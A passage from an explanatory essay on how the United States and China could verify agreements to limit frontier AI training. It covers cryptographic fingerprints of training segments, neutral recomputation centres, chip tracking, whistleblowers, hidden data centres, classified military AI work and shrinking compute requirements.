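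The United States and China could agree, for example, that an American company may train a new model only with approved code and on approved kinds of data.

1. The company divides the training run into 10,000 segments. For each one, it saves a copy of the model at the start, together with the code and data it used.
2. It runs these files through a standard formula that produces a short string of characters, the fingerprint. Changing even one digit in the files would produce a different fingerprint, and nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the files.
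3. It sends each fingerprint to the Chinese government straight away. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful, but the company can no longer alter its records without being caught.
4. When training is over, the two sides pick 150 segments at random.
5. The company takes the files for those segments to the neutral data centre. Computers there recalculate the fingerprints to make sure the files are the originals. They then repeat the training in each segment and check that it produces the model saved at the start of the next one.
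6. A program that both sides have read checks whether the code and data follow the rule. The centre reports only whether each segment passed, and erases the files.

If the company broke the rule in 2% of the segments, the chance that at least one of them would be in the sample is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

The centre would have to repeat only 1.5% of the training. As with the mailbox proposed for enrichment plants, the company has to commit to its account of the training before it knows what the centre will check.

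The neutral centre could also protect the inspectors' secrets. Harack points out that a test of whether a model can help build biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge. A company that saw the questions in advance could train its model to pass the test. In the neutral centre, the Chinese side could run such a test without seeing the model, and the company would never see the questions.

The fingerprints prove that the company handed over its original records, but not that those records describe everything its chips did. A company could keep accurate records of a permitted run while using other chips for a forbidden one. The other side would therefore need to account for all the chips and confirm that the fingerprints came from the actual hardware, for example by using devices that copy the traffic between machines.

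Another problem is that repeating a calculation may give a slightly different answer, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The check has to allow for these small differences, and a clever cheat might hide something in them. The neutral centre would also attract spies, since it would briefly hold copies of both countries' most valuable models.

### How ready the tools are

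Some of this technology already works. Harack reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a system that let organisations inspect code together and then run it on private data from more than one of them. Harack thinks companies and safety institutes could use it at scale today. But it relies on confidential computing, which Harack would not trust with state secrets.

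The tools rivals would use to check each other's AI training are at an earlier stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification tools on servers with H100 chips. The team decides what to test and publishes the results, including failures.

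Lucid's arrangement is good because a company that builds verification tools has an interest in saying they work. But both projects are small. A rack usually holds a few dozen such chips, while the site Anthropic is leasing in Kentucky might hold about 200,000.

Choussat and Khoja think human inspectors could verify a slowdown until better tools exist. They say their plan might sustain the slowdown for many years, giving the two countries time to build those tools. They are right that people can start sooner than untested machines. But the inspectors would see everything in the early years, before the tools to protect secrets were ready. If a rival government copied a method during that time, later tools couldn't undo it.

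A more cautious plan would send people to do only what machines can't yet do reliably. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, attach the monitoring devices and make sure nobody tampered with them, but they would not read code or messages. They would work much like the Americans at Votkinsk, who measured what came out of the gate and never went inside the factory. They would miss things a whole-lab inspector might catch, such as an engineer's message about a plan to break the rules, but both governments would find them much easier to admit.

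Such methods have drawn interest in China too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University, Dong argues that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Dong also wants tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, and says developers need not be the only ones who hold them.

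### What scholars and governments have agreed so far

On November 24, 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), by twelve scholars from China, the United States and elsewhere. The paper draws on past cooperation between countries and examines how to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that someone can check. It discusses three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Whole-lab inspection would presumably be a form of oversight, and the fingerprint method a form of proof.

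Shih and colleagues regard human inspection and cryptography as complementary, so governments could use both. They are much more cautious than Choussat and Khoja, saying that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. Distrust could be a serious obstacle, since each country would worry about back doors in monitoring devices made by the other.

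It might help if American and Chinese researchers worked on the verification tools together. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) weighed the risk that joint research would spread dangerous abilities or sensitive information, and found verification a relatively suitable area for cooperation. American and Soviet scientists did something similar during the Cold War. In 1988, they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of estimating their size. Two years later, the two countries ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit underground tests.

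The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in July that the two countries take the more modest step of sharing ways to test AI for safety. It notes that Chinese regulators already require companies to register many models and have them tested, so Americans might learn something from China's experience. Sharing a test reveals little about the models it is meant for. But neither government would learn from this whether the other's companies were using the test, or what they did with the results.

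Official talks have been modest too. An AI dialogue was one of the main results of the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that disputes over access, verification and security could easily derail the dialogue. It also warned that China had no agency with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI. Beijing would therefore have to decide who its inspectors were before the two countries could agree on inspections.

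In September, less than two weeks after the American accusations about distillation, the two sides agreed to continue the talks and discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). By late November, Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* was describing both a formal dialogue and an emergency channel for incidents. A notification system relies on each government to report its own companies' accidents, and neither has announced a plan to let the other's inspectors check those reports.

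Better tools may not be enough to change that. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya doesn't expect the possibility of verification alone to persuade governments to slow down, but argues that having the tools ready could be decisive if leaders suddenly came to see AI as an extreme danger. Even then, the terms of a slowdown would be hard to agree on. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten China's access to trade to get a mutual one. American companies would also be reluctant to give up a lead, and whole-lab inspection would require them to show China how they got it.

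## Work that inspectors are not shown: hidden computing and classified projects

An American inspector who could read every message at DeepSeek could still miss a data centre that China had never declared. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem in Iraq, where they inspected the declared sites while the government secretly worked towards a bomb.

Two reports describe how governments might look for hidden AI work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks that could back one another up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) would begin by tracking the chips. Scher and Thiergart consider a government that might spend billions of dollars on cheating, which is a much harder opponent than a company trying to avoid a fine.

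### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues deal with AI work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to establish four things:

1. The country's companies really did the computing they declared.
2. That computing complied with the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. No large data centre is missing from the list, and neither is a scattered collection of chips that could do the same job.

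A government that wants to cheat will choose whichever of these the inspectors check least well, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest check. Whole-lab inspection would mainly help with the first three.

| Layer | What it checks | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | Each chip keeps a signed record of the programs and data it ran | Skilled attackers can probably defeat the features in existing chips |
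| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters measure power use, and a secure computer repeats samples of the declared work to see whether it explains the total | Small violations can hide in the measurement error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | A small, loyal group may keep quiet |
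| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Governments could fairly soon start using the three layers that rely on people. The technical layers need years of work, and Baker and colleagues expect governments could get around them until engineers solve many problems. Replacing chips with more secure ones would also be expensive. At $30,000 each, just 4 million Nvidia H100s would cost $120 billion.

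Although each layer could in principle establish all four things by itself, this is hard to believe for undeclared sites, because inspectors can't tap a cable in a building they don't know about. The technical layers would cover such sites by tracking every chip from the factory, or by locking chips so that they can't do forbidden work. But someone would still have to find the chips sold before those measures began. Finding a hidden data centre therefore depends mainly on chip records and on people.

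Until recently, a large AI project needed many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 300 people know about a secret project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. With 20 people, it is about 18%. The numbers in this example are invented, and a government would pick people who were less likely to talk, but the risk of a leak still rises sharply with the size of the group. AI that can do most of the engineering makes a small group more practical, although someone still has to build and maintain the data centre.

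### What a random check can miss

Even at declared sites, inspectors can't check everything. As an illustration, suppose that a company declares 1,000 training jobs and has misreported 5% of them. Inspectors pick 60 jobs at random. The chance that they find at least one false entry is about

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the company has misreported only one job, the chance falls to 60 in 1,000, or 6%. Inspectors would have to check 950 jobs to get back to 95%.

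A single forbidden job could matter, so inspectors would do better to sample chip-hours than jobs. If the forbidden job used 5% of the company's computing, 60 chip-hours picked at random would include at least one from that job about 95% of the time. Splitting the job into many smaller ones would not help the company, because the pieces would use the same number of chip-hours in total.

Inspectors can sample only the computing hours they know about. If a job ran on chips that are missing from the list, they cannot find it by sampling, however many entries they check.

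### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips more closely than buildings. Most data centres do no AI work, and some handle a government's most sensitive information, so inspecting them all would be very disruptive and achieve little. The ones that matter may also be fairly small, since developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. A data centre with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and hundreds of ordinary data centres draw more. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips.

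A search for an undeclared data centre might go like this:

1. Chip makers hand over records of every chip they have made and who bought it.
2. Inspectors count the chips at declared sites, where cameras make sure that none leave, and compare the total with the makers' records.
3. If too many chips are missing, analysts look for places that use more electricity than their stated purpose explains, and for cooling equipment or waste heat in satellite images.
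4. Inspectors check the records of companies that supply other data centre equipment, and anyone who helped to build or run the site can report it confidentially.
5. The inspecting country asks for an explanation or a visit.

Choussat and Khoja propose a simpler version that relies mainly on sales records, with satellite images and electricity use as an extra precaution. They think this would let the United States and China "confidently measure the number of chips that exist."

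Baker and colleagues are less confident about satellites and suppliers' records, and treat them as supplements to the six layers. A determined government could probably get round any one of them, but doing so creates new risks. For example, hiding a data centre from satellites takes unusual construction work, which means bringing in specialists who might talk.

How many missing chips would matter? As an illustration, take 30,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and assume that they achieve 40% of this on average. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they perform

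30,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 10²⁶ operations

This is the threshold in California's SB 53.

Thirty thousand chips is a tiny share of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of these were running. A register that covered 99.8% of the running chips would still miss 32,000. The other 4 million, which buyers had not yet switched on, would be even harder to track.

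The supply has grown a lot since then. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li puts the growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times in a year. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. At that rate, Broadcom alone ships the equivalent of 30,000 H100s in less than a day and a half.

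Public estimates are far too rough to reveal a gap of this size. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end of most ranges is about twice the low end, and the database leaves out some manufacturers. The chip makers' own records would be much better, but they would have to be accurate to a fraction of one per cent, and some makers are Chinese companies whose government could be the one under suspicion.

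However, a secret project with 30,000 chips could not keep up in an open race. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's computing power in 2025 at about 1.7 million H100s, more than 50 times as much. A government that wanted to overtake OpenAI in secret would probably have to hide hundreds of thousands of chips, and chip records would have a good chance of revealing them. But during a slowdown, a small hidden project could gain on companies that had agreed to stop.

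Inspectors also have to search quickly. Daley points out that finding a forbidden training run after the model has been trained and copied gives them information but no warning. If chip makers reported their sales every three months, a 100-day run could be almost over before the next report arrived.

### AI companies with classified work

Some hidden computing may belong to the companies that inspectors are visiting. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be easier where civilian firms with no security role own the sites, but the leading American AI companies no longer fit that description.

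In June and July 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That June Anthropic also announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies, and said agencies were already using them in classified settings. OpenAI had agreed in January to supply models for a supercomputer at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that such ties make it more serious if hackers steal a company's technology, and create opportunities to build frontier AI directly into American defence and deterrence.

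Some of the terms came out in a public dispute in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said the models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety controls, and that its employees with security clearances would stay involved.

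The same question arises in China. In June 2025 a senior American official accused DeepSeek of helping China's military and intelligence services. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so the Chinese military could also use the models without the company's help.

An inspector at one of the American companies could probably see how the company trained the general model behind the government version. The inspector might also learn how much a contract was worth and how many chips the company had set aside for it. But the classified data used to adapt a model would almost certainly be off limits, as would the questions officials ask the model. An employee who described either to a Chinese inspector could go to prison.

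Even some safety tests are secret. Asia Society reports that an American executive order of June 2026 began a classified process for evaluating models, focused on cyberattacks. Companies take part voluntarily. The government may therefore learn things about a model's most dangerous abilities that it would not share with a foreign inspector.

How much this matters depends on the rule. If the rule limits the size of training runs, inspectors could count the chips going into a classified data centre without going inside, much as the Americans stayed outside the factory at Votkinsk. With the same assumptions as before, 3,000 chips would need more than two and a half years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors would also have to check that the chips were not contributing to a larger run elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips, so that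 the chips can run a model that answers questions but can't efficiently train one with other groups.

This works only if the classified chips are separate from the rest. Daley notes that the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, because doing so could make verification much harder. But a government worried about spies would be tempted to put them there.

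Inspectors would need to look more closely to check rules about military use. *AI Verification*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Mittelsteadt, 2021), proposes that they examine only selected parts of a system's software, such as the part that controls the use of force, and confirm that no AI can control it. The army could keep everything else private, but it would still have to show a rival some of its weapons software, which would reveal much more than showing a covered warhead.

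### What a closed door shows

Choussat and Khoja's article on whole-lab inspection started an argument about classified sites in the comments on LessWrong. One side says these sites will be closed to inspectors because security agencies will resist giving up an advantage in such an important technology. This side also doubts that outsiders can tell research from the ordinary use of finished models.

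The other side replies that outsiders don't need to know what the chips are doing. Chip factories are very hard to hide, so governments can work out where large numbers of chips are. If a country won't let inspectors see the chips, the refusal is a warning, and its rivals would be justified in responding with pressure or even sabotage. On this view, governments already treat uranium enrichment plants in much the same way.

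The nuclear record is less reassuring. Iran had altered the suspect building at Parchin before inspectors got in. Israel and the United States eventually bombed Iranian nuclear sites, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Sabotaging a Chinese or American military data centre would be far more dangerous because both countries have them.

Refusing an inspection is good evidence of cheating only if a cheating government is much more likely to refuse than an honest one. Both would refuse to open an intelligence agency's data centre, since any government has legitimate reasons to keep foreigners out. If the United States and China each had dozens of sites closed to inspectors, the other side would learn very little from one more refusal.

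The two countries could make the evidence clearer by agreeing on a maximum number of chips for each classified site. Each government could then keep inspectors out of its sites as long as they could count the chips going in, and any chips above the limit would be a violation whatever they were used for. But each country would learn roughly how much computing power the other's armed forces had, and the armed forces might object to that too.

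### Companies outside an agreement

Inspectors could visit every frontier company and still miss most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were probably using fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025. AI companies often rent their chips, so it is more practical to start with the owners. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total. Inspecting those five would leave out the other 29%, which is equivalent to more than 4 million H100s.

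Some of those chips are in countries that might not join an agreement. A Chinese or American company could rent computing there, or a local company could train its own model. Daley says a real system would depend on the cooperation of other countries that host chips and cloud services. Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep the chips in countries that cooperate. Restricting chips this way gives countries outside the agreement a reason to join, but also a reason to make their own chips.

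Downloadable models are harder to oversee. Inspectors could examine such a model while the company was training it, but after release anyone can copy the weights and no one can recall them. A user could then give the model new skills through post-training, using too few chips to attract attention. Scher and Thiergart think that if a dangerous model were available to download, governments might have to monitor the use of finished models as well as their training. Because small models already run on laptops, this could mean monitoring ordinary people's computers.

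An agreement would therefore need to include these developers before they released anything dangerous. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with large revenues, so a small company could train a very capable model and give it away without ever having to publish a safety framework.

### When fewer chips are enough

Gaps in inspection coverage become more serious as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If that rate continued, about 3,300 chips could do the work of today's 30,000 two years from now, and about 370 could do it four years from now. At 1.2 kilowatts each, 370 chips would draw less than half a megawatt. A university or an ordinary business could own that many, and electricity records would be unlikely to reveal them.

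Progress could be faster if AI takes over more of the research. More kinds of chips may also become useful. The *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, published in March 2026 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes a growing market for chips designed to run finished models. These chips would probably be inefficient for the main stage of training, if they worked at all, but a determined government might use them anyway. Inspectors might then have to track them too.

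Even if inspectors found every chip, a company with better training methods could obey the limit on computing and still produce a model the limit was meant to prevent. Governments could lower the limit every year, but they would then have to inspect more and more places.

Baker and colleagues see inspection as a way to keep watch on the most advanced models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread. They don't think inspection can hold back an ability forever. If governments needed longer, they could limit chip production and perhaps the expensive experiments that lead to better training methods. To enforce limits on experiments, inspectors would need to know what a company's researchers were trying, which is the information the company would least like a competitor to have.
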